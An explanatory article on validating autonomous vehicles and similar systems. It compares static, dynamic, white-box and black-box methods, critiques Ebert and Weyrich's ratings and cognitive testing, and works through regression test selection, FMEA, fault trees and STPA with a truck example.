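# Static and dynamic validation of autonomous systems, and the place of black-box validation

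## What static, dynamic, white-box and black-box validation mean

An autonomous system chooses its own actions to reach a goal in surroundings that its makers could not fully know in advance. Examples include driverless trucks, aircraft collision avoiders and software agents. An automated machine such as a bottling line, by contrast, carries out steps that engineers fixed beforehand. Validating an autonomous system means checking that it does what people need in the place where they will use it. Haberstock, Löcklin and Weyrich point out in *Validierung Autonomer Systeme* that this is complicated by the system having to work without human supervision, so no one is there to catch its mistakes.

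Engineers do this checking in very different ways. Suppose a car cuts in close ahead of an automated truck on a motorway. A hazard analyst, working from documents, lists what could go wrong with the truck's response, such as braking so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. A prover describes the truck's control rules and the car's possible movements mathematically and tries to show that no cut-in within stated limits ends in a collision. A simulation tester runs the truck's software on a virtual motorway and repeats the cut-in thousands of times with different gaps, speeds and weather. A road tester takes the truck into ordinary traffic and records what it does when real drivers cut in.

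### Verification and validation

Verification means checking whether a system meets its stated requirements. NASA's systems engineering handbook describes this as showing, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration, that the product meets each "shall" statement in the requirements. Validation means checking whether the product serves its purpose in its intended environment.

A truck can pass verification and fail validation. If the requirements say only that it shall restore a gap of 50 metres as fast as its brakes allow, a truck that makes an emergency stop at every cut-in meets them but endangers the traffic behind it. *Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Ebert and Weyrich, 2019) describes a similar real accident. A driver had a heart attack, and his automated car kept driving and killed a mother and her child while avoiding a tree. The German version of the article, *Validierung Automatisierter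 und Autonomer Fahrzeuge*, attributes the fault to the requirements, which did not make the car anticipate the consequences of its manoeuvre. Verification against those requirements could not have exposed the problem.

### Reading the system or running it

A static technique examines documents, models, code or the weights of a neural network (the numbers it acquires in training) without running the system. A dynamic technique runs the system, or part of it, and observes what it does. The two find different things. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers, distinguishes a human error, the defect it leaves in the product, and the failure that may follow when the defective part runs. For example, a programmer might mean the truck to brake when the gap is short *and* the car ahead is slower, but type "or". A colleague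 can find that defect by reading the code, but a tester who runs the truck sees only the failure, which is needless braking behind a car that is already pulling away. Someone must then reproduce the failure and trace it to the faulty line.

Static validation can also begin before there is anything to run. A testing textbook published by dpunkt recommends reviewing specifications for contradictions, gaps and ambiguities before programmers implement them. Static validation is weak at finding problems that appear only in operation, and *Testing Software Systems* (Ebert, Bajaj and Weyrich, 2022) gives processor load as an example. It adds that analysis tools report so many deficiencies that most engineers switch the warnings off.

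Running a system can show that it has defects but cannot show that it has none, and testing everything is impossible outside trivial cases. ISTQB applies this rule to all testing, including reviews and static analysis. Mathematical proof, which ISTQB counts separately from testing, can establish that a failure is impossible, but only for the model used in the proof.

### How much of the inside the tester uses

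A white-box method uses knowledge of the system's internals, a grey-box method uses some of that knowledge, and a black-box method uses only inputs and outputs. Ebert and Weyrich show that a function test, which checks whether a function meets its specification, can be black-box or white-box. In black-box testing, the tester picks traffic scenarios from the specification and watches the brakes. A white-box tester instead looks at the code to pick inputs that exercise particular lines, and can then report which code and data the tests covered.

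That report is a measure of coverage, meaning how much of the code, the possible situations or the possible states the tests have reached. Some measures of code coverage are much stricter than others. Branch coverage, or C1, requires every decision in the code to come out both true and false at least once. For the truck's braking rule, two tests are enough: one in which the gap is short and the car ahead is slower, and one in which neither holds. Both would pass even if "or" had been typed in place of "and". Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself. That takes three tests here: both conditions true, only the gap short, and only the car slower. With the typing error, the truck brakes in all three tests when it should brake only in the first.

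For an autonomous system, coverage of situations usually matters more than coverage of code. RoboticLab's *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy* defines coverage as the completeness of validation over the operational design domain, the range of conditions the product is designed for. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives ways to measure it. For example, if we describe the cut-in by only two features, the gap the car leaves and its speed relative to the truck, each test is a point on a graph. The radius of the largest circle that fits on the graph without touching a point then measures the size of the largest untested region. Corso and colleagues call this radius the dispersion and warn that it becomes hard to compute when situations have many features.

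Testers can instead measure how many of the possible states of the truck and its surroundings the tests have visited. Some states may be unreachable whatever the other drivers do, so the figure can stay low however long testing goes on. Corso and colleagues also count a statistical rule as coverage, under which testing is complete once testers are highly confident that the chance of failure is below a chosen limit. A claim of "full coverage" therefore means little unless it states which measure was used. Tests on a dry road at noon could satisfy MC/DC for every line of the braking code without covering rain, darkness or ice.

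### Why learning and updates strain older methods

Car makers traditionally organise development as a V, with each kind of test on one side matched to a design or requirement document on the other. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* identifies five areas in which autonomous vehicles fit this scheme badly. They include complex requirements, algorithms that do not always respond in the same way, and inductive learning, in which a component learns its behaviour from examples.

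Inductive learning undermines this scheme the most. When a component has learned to recognise vehicles from labelled pictures, no document states how it does so, and a tester has nothing to check its inner workings against. Code coverage also becomes less informative. A neural network typically performs the same arithmetic on every picture, with its behaviour stored in the weights, so a single picture may exercise nearly all of the code and reveal almost nothing. A car can therefore crash because of what it has learned, even if every line of its code is correct. Ebert and Weyrich explain one crash by saying that a car that has learned to ignore white clouds will drive into an obstacle that looks like one.

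Frequent updates make regression testing harder. Regression testing means retesting after a change to check that what worked before still works. Testers usually save effort by repeating only the tests for the changed component, but Haberstock and colleagues give reasons why this fails. The software changes constantly, through over-the-air updates and learning. A change in one module of a distributed system can disrupt a distant one, so testing only the changed module is not enough, but retesting the whole system each time costs too much. Where behaviour is non-deterministic, the same test can also give different results on different runs. Retraining a neural network adds to the problem because it can change weights throughout the network, so no part of it can be treated as unchanged.

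Regression testing is still useful for such systems, so Ebert and Weyrich go too far when they conclude that classic regression testing "will certainly not work". Haberstock and colleagues, including Weyrich, recommend a core set of critical scenarios that the software must pass after every change, and a larger set before each release. This is ordinary regression testing, and it will still catch a truck that can no longer handle a cut-in it used to handle. But engineers can no longer assume that behaviour they did not mean to change needs no new test.

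### Three separate distinctions

Whether a technique is static or dynamic does not determine whether it is white-box or black-box, or whether a person or a program carries it out. These three distinctions are easy to confuse. The familiar examples are an engineer reading code for static validation and a machine sending inputs for black-box validation, but other combinations are also common in practice.

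Static validation can be black-box. A reviewer can search the truck's requirements for contradictions without running the system or knowing its internals, which may not exist yet. If the requirements are in a formal language, a program can do the same search. Static checks of code can also be automated. ASTQB, the American testing board, describes static testing as done by manual review or with a tool.

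Dynamic validation can be white-box. The Stanford AI Lab describes white-box approaches that use knowledge of a system's design to construct difficult scenarios and then evaluate how the system behaves in them. An engineer can do this manually, for example by asking a colleague to cut in on a test track from an angle at which the truck's radar is known to lose objects. A tool that generates inputs to reach every branch of the braking code does it automatically. Black-box validation can also be entirely manual, as when an observer sits in the cab and notes where a safety driver misreads the display.

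Published classifications do not always match the definitions above. Ebert and Weyrich's table of methods lists fault injection as static, but by these definitions it is dynamic, because engineers who force a voltage change on a circuit learn its effect only by running the system.

### The 2019 map

Ebert and Weyrich map the techniques along two of the three distinctions. The horizontal axis shows transparency, from white box on the left to black box on the right. The vertical axis shows automation, from manual at the bottom to automatic at the top. They value automation because it makes retesting easier after each update.

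| | White box | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic** | Simulation | Simulation; brute-force use in the real world; intelligent validation |
| **Manual** | Function tests; fault injection; misuse, abuse and confuse cases; failure mode and effects analysis and fault tree analysis; simulation | Experiments and empirical test strategies; simulation; brute-force use in the real world; tests of specific qualities, such as penetration and usability tests |

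"Brute force" here means driving a finished vehicle through real traffic and recording everything. "Intelligent validation" covers methods in which artificial intelligence selects or generates the test cases. The authors' own version, cognitive testing, compares a system's behaviour with explicit rules. The map has no axis for static and dynamic, so its manual white-box corner includes both function tests, which run the system, and failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers do on paper.

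Simulation appears in all four boxes, partly because the word covers several set-ups. Engineers can place a model of the controller, its actual code or its actual hardware "in the loop" with a simulated world. They can choose the simulated scenarios by hand or let a program choose them, and they may or may not look inside the controller. Brute-force driving appears in two boxes for a similar reason. In the German version, people select the scenarios in the manual box, while in the automatic box the aim is to run as wide a variety as possible.

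The positions vary even across the authors' own papers. *Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ebert and Weyrich, 2019), an English version for the car industry, has the same arrangement as the table. *Systematic Validation for Automated Driving* (Ebert and Weyrich, 2021) removes simulation from the manual white-box corner and leaves brute force only in the automated black-box corner. Ebert and colleagues then listed integration tests and security tests each as white-box, black-box and grey-box. A position on the map therefore describes one way of using a technique rather than a fixed property of it.

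InfoQ's *Validation of Autonomous Systems*, a later version of the article, colours the upper-right corner red to mark it as the focus. It describes this corner as efficient black-box validation that also provides the transparency trusted systems would need. Whether that description makes sense depends on what "black box" means.

### Three meanings of "black box"

Ebert and Weyrich say that black box on the map means "no insight to the method and coverage". This definition describes the validation and, taken literally, undermines their proposal, because a method that made its coverage transparent would then count as white-box.

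In the German version, black-box validation means that the tester does not see, or does not need to see, the software and data under test. The proposal is coherent under this definition, because a tester can know exactly which cut-ins the truck has faced, and how much of the range of possible cut-ins they cover, without examining the truck's software.

Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. They write *f* for the function that turns a sequence of disturbances **x**, such as another driver's manoeuvres, into a sequence of states **s** = *f*(**x**). A black-box method can test as many sequences **x** as its budget allows and record the resulting states, but it cannot analyse the system's part in *f*. On this view, complexity matters more than secrecy. Engineers can verify properties of a small neural network from its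 weights, but a network with millions or billions of parameters is generally too large for such analysis and has to undergo black-box validation, even when its owner has access to every weight.

These definitions can classify the same validation differently. Suppose the truck's maker holds all the source code, tests the truck only in simulation, and logs every scenario and the share of the design domain it covers. Under the map's definition, this is not black-box validation, because the coverage is known. Under the German definition it is, because the testers do not need the code. Under Corso and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether the truck's software is simple enough to analyse, though they allow that testers may treat even a white-box system as a black box when knowing its design does not help.

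From here on, "black-box" describes a method that uses only the inputs and outputs of the system under test. This definition is closest to the German version, and it treats coverage as a separate question for each method. The tester can still look at everything outside the system, including the exact position of every simulated car on the motorway. In most cases, however, a black-box method can't prove that the system has no failures. Corso and colleagues note that showing this from samples alone could take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of them, which is why black-box methods usually look for failures instead.

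Some of what Ebert and Weyrich place in the upper right corner is grey-box by this definition. Their procedure for checking software updates requires knowledge of the system's internals, because it starts from a specification of each component and of how the components should interact.

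## Expert ratings and the case for automated black-box testing

Ebert and Weyrich rated ten techniques in a table separate from the map, which does not show how well a technique works. They gave each technique a plus, a zero or a minus for coverage, effectiveness and efficiency, and noted how engineers would apply it again after a software change. They published the table twice in 2019, in the magazine *IEEE Software* and in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, their article for the car-engineering magazine *ATZ*. The ratings below come from *IEEE Software*, with the *ATZ* rating in brackets where the two differ.

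| Technique | Coverage | Effectiveness | Efficiency | After a software change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 0 | 0 | Repeat affected scenarios |
| Function tests | 0 | + (0) | + | Repeat tests of affected functions |
| Integration tests | 0 | + | + | Generate the test cases again |
| Fault injection | – | + (–) | – | Introduce a few selected defects |
| Misuse, abuse and confuse cases | 0 | + | + | Reuse the existing cases |
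| Failure mode and effects analysis, fault tree analysis | 0 | + | + | Retest changed components |
| Experiments and empirical tests | + | + | 0 | Repeat for the changed function |
| Penetration tests and fuzzing | – | – (0) | + | Retest affected components |
| Brute-force driving | 0 | + | – | Repeat the drives |
| Intelligent validation | + | + | + | Reuse generated tests from a dependency database |

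An integration test checks whether components work together. Misuse, abuse and confuse cases are written descriptions of situations to guard against, such as a driver falling asleep at the wheel or an attacker sending false signals. Fuzzing feeds a system many random or malformed inputs to see whether it breaks.

Ebert and Weyrich support the ratings with short lists of strengths and weaknesses. Simulation saves money and lets teams develop hardware and software separately, but it takes a lot of computing power and covers only scenarios that someone already knows. Function tests can check the truck's sensing, decisions and actions one by one, but they don't show whether the whole truck works. Integration tests partly fill that gap, although testers easily miss some of the many interfaces and have trouble tracing a failure to its source. The two paper analyses help designers foresee failures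 at interfaces but take much expert labour. Brute-force driving tests everything at once in real conditions, but most of the test cases are redundant. Intelligent validation automates most of the work and takes account of how functions depend on each other and on the surroundings. Its listed weaknesses are a laborious set-up, heavy computing and a shortage of methods and tools.

### How far to trust the ratings

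Ebert and Weyrich do not explain who chose the ratings, what a plus means or which systems they had in mind. Coverage is the vaguest column, because it could refer to code, situations or states. The ratings also do not always follow from the reasons beside them. Simulation and intelligent validation both need heavy computing, and intelligent validation also needs a laborious set-up, yet it gets a plus for efficiency while simulation gets a zero. For brute-force driving, Ebert and Weyrich list "comprehensive view and coverage" as a strength and "unclear coverage" as a weakness.

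The two versions came out at about the same time but differ on three of the ten effectiveness ratings. For function tests there is a visible reason, since the *ATZ* list adds the complaint that they concentrate too much on single components. Fault injection has the best possible rating in one version and the worst in the other, although both list almost the same strengths and weaknesses for it.

The row on fault injection may mix up two techniques, which would explain its odd label, "static". Ebert and Weyrich's text describes engineers disturbing running hardware, but the table gives the purpose as estimating how many defects remain. That purpose fits defect seeding, in which engineers plant known defects in the software and see how many a check finds. If reviewers find 8 of 10 planted defects and 40 genuine ones, they have probably found about 80% of the genuine ones, which would leave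 about 10. This assumes that genuine defects are as easy to find as planted ones. Seeding is static when reviewers only read the code. It would make sense to rate one technique plus and the other minus, but Ebert and Weyrich do not separate them.

Intelligent validation is the only technique with three pluses. Integration tests, misuse cases and the paper analyses also get a plus for both effectiveness and efficiency in both versions, so intelligent validation leads them only on coverage. The authors give no figure to support its plus for coverage, and they were developing the technique themselves. Their opinion is a reason to try intelligent validation, but it isn't evidence that the technique finds more failures.

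### Four premises and a missing one

In addition to the evidence in the table, Ebert and Weyrich argue that engineers who write tests by hand overlook situations, that road testing costs too much and is repetitive, that frequent updates require constant retesting, and that people will trust autonomous systems only if validation is transparent. They conclude that testing must become automatic and intelligent, and they place such testing in the black-box corner of their map.

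Handwritten tests can miss cases. Someone listing cut-ins may think of rain and darkness but forget a low sun. An automated test program has blind spots too, because it varies only what people set it up to vary. If they let it vary the gap, the speed and the light, it may find bad combinations that no engineer would have thought of, but it will never test what happens when a ladder falls from the car ahead.

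The paper emphasizes how much data road testing produces, with a stereo camera alone generating 100 gigabytes per kilometre. The later version on InfoQ gives the figure as 100 gigabytes per minute, which is the same amount only at 60 kilometres an hour. The paper also objects that road testing is repetitive, which is a more serious problem because a truck can drive for days without meeting a dangerous cut-in. This is a reason to choose situations deliberately, which engineers can do on a test track or in a simulation, by hand or with a program.

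Frequent updates are the best reason to automate testing. A team that needs two months to run its tests can't keep up with software that changes every two weeks. Ebert and Weyrich expect that some safety-critical systems will eventually not be allowed to start without the latest software, which would leave even less time for slow manual checks.

The link between transparency and trust is weaker. Ebert and Weyrich write that public confidence "depends heavily on algorithmic transparency and continuous validation", and that autonomous systems must be at least ten times better than systems with human operators, but they give no evidence for either claim. *Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* even mentions that people keep flying after fatal software faults because they know that manufacturers develop aircraft safely. This example counts against the link, because those passengers trust a safety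 record and the process behind it without understanding the flight software.

Even if all four premises hold, they do not favour black-box testing over white-box testing. White-box tools that generate tests from the code also spare engineers from devising them and can run after each update. The demand for transparency is, if anything, a reason to examine the system's internals. The argument also needs the premise that testers cannot examine those internals or would gain little from doing so. This is often true of a supplier's component whose code is secret and of a neural network too large to analyse, but not of the ordinary code around the network, such as a handwritten braking rule.

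### What can be transparent from outside

"Transparent" can mean that testers know which situations they have covered, or that they know why the system acts as it does. A black-box method can achieve the first with only a log of the tests. In the German version, Ebert and Weyrich promise both transparency about the scenarios covered and a way of tracing results back into the algorithms. Tracing requires access to the system's internals, so a method that offers it is at least grey-box. In a 2021 talk, Ebert and Weyrich listed "white-box architecture information", such as rules, components and signals, among the inputs for designing tests.

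The German version also describes a dilemma for conventional testing. Testers can run any number of realistic scenarios and still be unable to show that the system behaves correctly, because its control algorithm is hidden and situations it has learned may overlap with situations it has not. The same is true when an intelligent program selects the scenarios. A better choice of cut-ins makes testers more likely to find a failure, but if they find none, they know no more than before about why the truck braked correctly. Cognitive testing is intended to overcome this problem.

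### Cognitive testing step by step

The procedure starts with a database of scenarios and disturbances. For each critical situation, engineers define a target behaviour as a set of rules drawn from laws, experience, expert judgement, simulations and the guidelines of ethics committees. People should be able to read and check these rules. For the truck, one might be: "If a slower car cuts in and leaves a short gap, brake moderately at once."

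A program then turns a scenario into signals for the system's interfaces, such as simulated camera and radar signals or messages from other vehicles and control units. The program also varies conditions such as the lighting. The truck's software reacts as if it were on the road, and the tester records what it does.

Next, the program extracts rules from the recorded behaviour. Suppose the truck brakes moderately at once in every daylight test with a short gap, but when the sun is low behind the other car, it waits until the gap has almost closed and then brakes hard. The program might summarise this as "if the gap is short and the light is normal, brake moderately at once" and "if the gap is short and the sun is low, brake late and hard". The second rule differs from the target rule. Ebert and Weyrich would base validation and certification on such deviations.

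The extracted rules are often fuzzy, so their terms apply by degree. A gap of 10 metres might count as fully short, one of 30 metres as half short and one of 50 metres as not short. Fuzzy rules suit behaviour that changes gradually, but they complicate the comparison because somebody must decide how far a half-short gap excuses late braking.

Haberstock and colleagues add a feedback loop. An AI program uses the size of the deviation to judge how critical a scenario is, then selects further tests in the same region. After the failure in low sun, it would try other sun angles and gaps. They aim for high coverage with few tests, but the selection favours regions where the program has already found large deviations, so it can miss an isolated failure elsewhere in the design domain.

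The rules also provide less transparency than they appear to. They summarise the truck's behaviour in the tests, and the neural network may not contain anything like them. If every car in the low-sun tests happened to be white, a rule about white cars would fit the results as well as a rule about the sun, and only further tests could distinguish between them. The InfoQ version acknowledges that such rules are typically hard to understand. It describes using them in a safety case or in homologation, the official approval of a vehicle, as an open challenge, even though approval was one of the method's purposes.

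Target rules must be precise enough for a program to check. If a law requires only a safe distance, the rule must state that distance as a number, which depends on speed, load and road surface. Cognitive testing also cannot reveal that a target rule is missing. The requirements behind the fatal accident with the tree had such a gap, and if the target rules had had the same gap, the comparison would have shown no deviation.

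### Choosing which tests to repeat

Ebert and Weyrich's second proposal is for a program that works out which tests an update makes necessary. The procedure has six steps:

1. Model each component and the dependencies between components.
2. Develop a test strategy.
3. Identify what has changed.
4. Combine the models of the components that matter for the change.
5. Analyse the effects of the change.
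6. Select the tests that give the necessary coverage with the least effort.

The fifth step uses model checking, in which a program explores a model's behaviour to see whether it violates a requirement. The program combines the component models *N*₁, *N*₂ and so on into one model *N*, and the correctness conditions *Φ*₁, *Φ*₂ and so on from their specifications into *Φ*. It then checks whether *N* ⊨ *Φ*, meaning that *N* satisfies all the conditions.

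Take a simplified version of the truck. Its radar passes signals to a tracker, which follows other vehicles. The tracker feeds a planner, and the planner commands the brakes. Separately, a camera feeds a lane keeper, which steers. The truck has four regression tests:

| Test | Components exercised | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in on a dry road | Radar, tracker, planner, brakes | 10 minutes |
| Stationary queue ahead | Radar, tracker, planner, brakes | 15 minutes |
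| Lane keeping on a bend | Camera, lane keeper, steering | 20 minutes |
| Faded lane markings | Camera, lane keeper, steering | 15 minutes |

An update gives the radar a new filter that suppresses false alarms but increases the time it takes to report a vehicle from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. The radar's specification allows 0.4 seconds, so a test of the radar alone finds nothing wrong. But the brakes' specification requires them to respond within 0.8 seconds of a cut-in. The tracker, the planner and the brakes each take 0.2 seconds, so the update increases the total from 0.7 to 0.9 seconds. The engineers find this violation in the combined model before they run any tests.

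Suppose the engineers speed up the planner by 0.1 seconds, which brings the total down to the permitted 0.8. Both changes lie on the path from radar to brakes, so the program drops the two lane-keeping tests and cuts the hour of testing to 25 minutes. If the strategy requires only one test for each affected connection, the cut-in test is enough and takes 10 minutes. The engineers decide what counts as "necessary coverage", and the time saved depends heavily on that choice.

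The procedure can fail if the new filter runs on the same processor as the lane keeper and slows it down. No signal passes between them, so a model that records only signals contains no link, and the program skips the tests that would have revealed the problem. Ebert and Weyrich write that the method requires only the specifications of the control models and their "intended interaction" with other modules. It can find unexpected consequences of intended interactions, such as the added delay, but the model may omit interactions that nobody intended.

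Someone must also keep the models up to date. In *Composition of Modular Models for Verification of Distributed Automation Systems*, Zeller and Weyrich (2018) observe that a model of an overall automation system is seldom available or maintained, because the system is complex and its dependencies change. Combining small component models makes this easier, but each one must still match the current software. In the talk *Hey KITT kann ich Dir trauen*, Weyrich (2022) described digital twins of the software components, which a simulator uses to find errors caused by software changes, but a twin of outdated software would not help. Neural networks pose a further problem because no specification states what their weights should do.

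The first five steps can be done without running the truck's software. They amount to automated static analysis that uses knowledge of the design, and only the tests that follow are dynamic. The proposal therefore supports automation much better than black-box testing.

### No figures for faults found or time saved

Ebert and Weyrich do not report, in either 2019 article or the 2021 talk, how many faults either method found, how many it missed or how much testing it saved. In the talk, they described a test-selection algorithm "trained and tested for years", a demonstrator at the University of Stuttgart, collaboration with companies including Bosch and Daimler, and patents filed since 2019. They also presented Robo-Test, a university incubator for the technology. These details show investment and commercial interest in the idea, but include no result that an outsider could check.

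Haberstock and colleagues, writing from Weyrich's institute in 2021, were more cautious than the 2019 table. They sketched a validation tool for test engineers that would rank scenarios, suggest methods and report faults, but they deliberately left out fully automatic creation and execution of tests. They judged that fully automatic test development was impossible or would take massive effort with the technology of the time, and that this would remain so for a long time. Their judgement is hard to reconcile with the table's plus for efficiency.

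A suitable measurement would not be difficult to design. Researchers could collect past updates known to have introduced faults, run both the complete test set and the selected tests on each, and count the hours saved and the faults missed. *Machine learning-based test selection for simulation-based testing of self-driving cars software* evaluates a comparable idea, a tool called SDC-Scissor that predicts which simulated tests are unlikely to reveal a fault and skips them. Those results concern only SDC-Scissor, so cognitive testing and selection from a dependency model would still need their own tests.

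### What developers said they used

Surveys can at least show whether engineers have taken up automated methods. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey run from April to June 2019, so it describes practice at the time of Ebert and Weyrich's articles. Of the 129 people who began the survey, 110 had worked on autonomous systems or with model-based software engineering, in which developers design software as a model and often generate code from it. Among the 99 who named their industry, 40% worked in the space industry and only 9% in the car industry.

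Thirty-seven people answered a question about how they checked their design models. Testing accounted for 30%, simulation for 24%, manual review for 20% and automated analysis for 10%. Thirty-four people answered a separate question about the autonomous components themselves. Simulation-based testing came first with 20%, followed by unit and integration testing with 19% and manual review with 18%. Automated model analysis accounted for 3%.

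Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues describe the figures for models as percentages of respondents, but that can't be right for all of them. Three of 37 respondents are 8% and four are 11%, so no number of respondents gives 10%. Respondents could choose several methods, and the figures are probably shares of all the answers. If there were 50 answers, for example, 15 of the 37 respondents tested their models, which is 41% rather than 30%. Automated analysis is rare on either reading.

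The survey does not show why automated analysis was rare. Engineers may have tried it and found it useless, or they may have lacked tools, training or a customer who asked for it. The results are also a poor guide to systems that learn, because only 12% of the 58 components used machine learning. They do provide limited evidence about Ebert and Weyrich's premise on trust. Respondents reported moderate or major difficulty with system complexity for 67% of components and with uncertain surroundings for 57%, but with people's lack of trust for only 15%. This suggests that lack of trust did not hold most of these projects back, but it does not refute the premise, because the survey asked developers rather than the public.

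In the 2021 talk, Ebert and Weyrich also cited a client survey by Vector, the consulting firm that Ebert directs, as a sign that industry wanted efficient, high-quality engineering. The survey went to 2,700 people, and about 95 (3.5%) replied. They called this "good validity", but such a low response rate leaves plenty of room for bias, since people who already care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it.

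### What worried a carmaker's engineers in 2026

*From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from a single carmaker. Four of the carmaker's practitioners proposed twelve open questions about testing automated driving. Five practitioners, including one of those four, then rated the questions for importance and urgency on a five-point scale. Two questions tied for the highest average, 4.40: how a system's architecture affects the way engineers should test it, and how to argue that testing of an end-to-end system is complete. In an end-to-end system, a neural network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving commands, without separate modules for recognising objects and planning a path.

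With only five raters, a small change in scores could alter the ranking. An average of 4.40 is 22 points in total, and the next question, on whether simulations are credible, had 21, so one more point from one rater would have produced a three-way tie. The gap between two similar questions is more informative. The question of how to argue that testing is complete scored higher when it mentioned end-to-end systems than when it did not, where it scored only 3.40.

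That worry applies directly to selecting tests from a dependency model. The procedure saves time by showing which components a change affects and which it doesn't. If a single network does nearly everything, there are few components to separate, and engineers may have to repeat every test after retraining. The carmaker's raters did share Ebert and Weyrich's concern about updates. They gave 3.80, the fifth-highest score, to the question of how to reuse safety evidence when the software keeps changing.

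Song and colleagues then searched the research literature on the two leading questions. From 1,389 papers they kept 17, of which 16 present ways to generate critical scenarios and one deals with completeness. They showed these to 21 practitioners, eight of whom had helped to propose or rate the questions. The practitioners found most of the methods relevant. They particularly liked one that uses a vehicle's braking distance and acceleration to calculate the hardest situations it can still manage, because differences in performance show up most clearly near the limits of safety. They also thought a method for comparing two versions of a system could help with regression testing.

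The practitioners objected mostly on practical grounds. Many of the company's scenarios were recordings that engineers could not freely modify, so they could not easily adopt a method that needs to rearrange traffic. Several methods combine more tools than would easily fit into the existing workflow. The practitioners also doubted that some of the generated situations could occur on a road. The paper on completeness proposes collecting real examples of manoeuvres such as lane changes and generating plausible variations of them. The practitioners thought this highly relevant, but still wondered how much coverage to aim for and how much is achievable.

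These judgements are useful for deciding what to study and identifying what stands in the way of using it, but much less so for deciding which method finds the most failures, because practitioners reacted to summaries of the papers and did not run the methods on their own vehicles. Engineers also cannot report failures that their tests missed and that remain undiscovered, so a method that misses many failures can keep a good reputation for years. The carmaker's practitioners asked for a common framework for evaluating and comparing methods, which would replace their impressions with results.

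## Hazard analysis on paper

Researchers have already made some of the comparisons that the carmaker's practitioners wanted. These comparisons cover the paper analyses in the manual white-box corner of Ebert and Weyrich's map. An emergency braking system might use both a radar and a camera to detect vehicles ahead. A tracker combines their outputs, a planner determines when to brake, and a valve applies the brakes.

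### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take one component at a time, list the ways it could fail, and work out what each failure would do to the whole truck. They then score each failure for its severity, for how often it is likely to occur, and for how easily reviews and tests could overlook it. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, used five-point scales on which 5 is the worst score. The product of the three scores, called the risk priority number, then runs from 1 to 125. Part of the truck's table might look like this, with invented scores:

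| Component | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Ice blocks the signal | Truck brakes late, on the camera's report alone | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| Tracker | Loses a car during a cut-in | Truck does not brake | 5 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| Planner | Commands full braking for no reason | Vehicle behind hits the truck | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Brake valve | Sticks closed | Truck does not brake | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

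The engineers would deal with the tracker first and the valve last. They can later check a row by injecting its fault into a running system.

The order of priority is less reliable than it looks. On Sulaman and colleagues' scale, an occurrence score of 1 means a probability of 0.01% and a score of 5 means 50%. A failure that scores 5 is therefore 5,000 times as likely as one that scores 1, but its score raises the priority number only fivefold. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that such scores are ranks. They show which of two failures is worse but not by how much, so multiplying them is mathematically unsound.

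FMEA also considers failures one at a time. The table can have a row for the radar and another for the camera, but it has no row for both failing together.

### Fault trees

Fault tree analysis (FTA) handles combinations. Engineers start from an accident or failure, called the top event, and ask which events could cause it. They join these events with "and" or "or" and repeat the question until they reach basic events that they don't need to break down further. Suppose the top event *T* is that the truck does not brake for a car cutting in. This happens if the radar misses the car (*R*) and the camera also misses it (*C*), or if the valve sticks (*V*):

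*T* = (*R* and *C*) or *V*

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event and includes no unnecessary events. This tree has two, {*R*, *C*} and {*V*}. The combination {*R*, *V*} also stops the truck from braking, but it is not minimal because *V* alone is enough. The set {*V*} has only one member, which means the valve has no backup.

Suppose that in an emergency the radar misses the car with probability 0.01, the camera misses it with probability 0.02 and the valve sticks with probability 0.0001. If these events are independent, both sensors miss the car with probability 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, and

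P(*T*) = 1 − (1 − 0.0002)(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0003,

or about three emergencies in 10,000.

Independence means that one failure makes the others no more or less likely. Suppose that packed snow covers both sensors in one of every 1,000 emergencies, while each sensor's overall miss rate stays the same. Tests of the radar alone and the camera alone would show no change. But the probability that both sensors miss the car is now about 0.0012, and P(*T*) rises to about 0.0013, more than four times the first answer.

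Engineers can correct the tree by adding snow as a basic event, which creates a third minimal cut set, {snow}, but only if they think of it. Shared causes are especially hard to spot in components that learn. If the truck's maker trains the radar and camera networks on recordings from the same region, both may miss a type of vehicle that is rare there.

### Misuse, abuse and confuse cases

FMEA and fault trees focus on the machine, while misuse, abuse and confuse cases cover the people and surroundings it will meet. A misuse case involves someone using the truck wrongly without meaning harm, such as a mechanic who fits a metal bar in front of the radar. An abuse case involves someone who means harm, such as an attacker who sends false signals. A confuse case involves something the truck could misread, such as a trailer with a life-size photograph of a car on its back doors. Each case also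 includes what the truck should do, so testers can turn it into a test. Security engineers often call attacks misuse cases too.

Sulaman and colleagues summarise a 2007 experiment in which Stålhane and Sindre compared misuse cases with FMEA. Misuse cases worked better for failures in how people interact with a system, and FMEA worked better for failures in its inner workings.

### Hazards without a failed component

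Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as problems of control. Engineers first name the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the truck being too close to another vehicle to stop. They then draw who or what controls what, and which feedback each controller receives. For every command, they ask when it would be unsafe. The planner's command to brake can be unsafe in four ways:

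- The planner does not brake when a car cuts in.
- It brakes hard with another vehicle close behind.
- It brakes too late.
- It releases the brakes before the gap is safe again.

Finally, the engineers look for ways each unsafe action could occur. Suppose a car cuts in on a bend and then leaves the radar's field of view. The tracker deletes any vehicle it has not detected for half a second, so the planner treats the road as empty and releases the brakes. Every component has met its specification, so an FMEA that looks only for broken components would miss this hazard. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) gives a further reason to look for such hazards: vehicles that drive cooperatively depend on each other even when different companies designed them.

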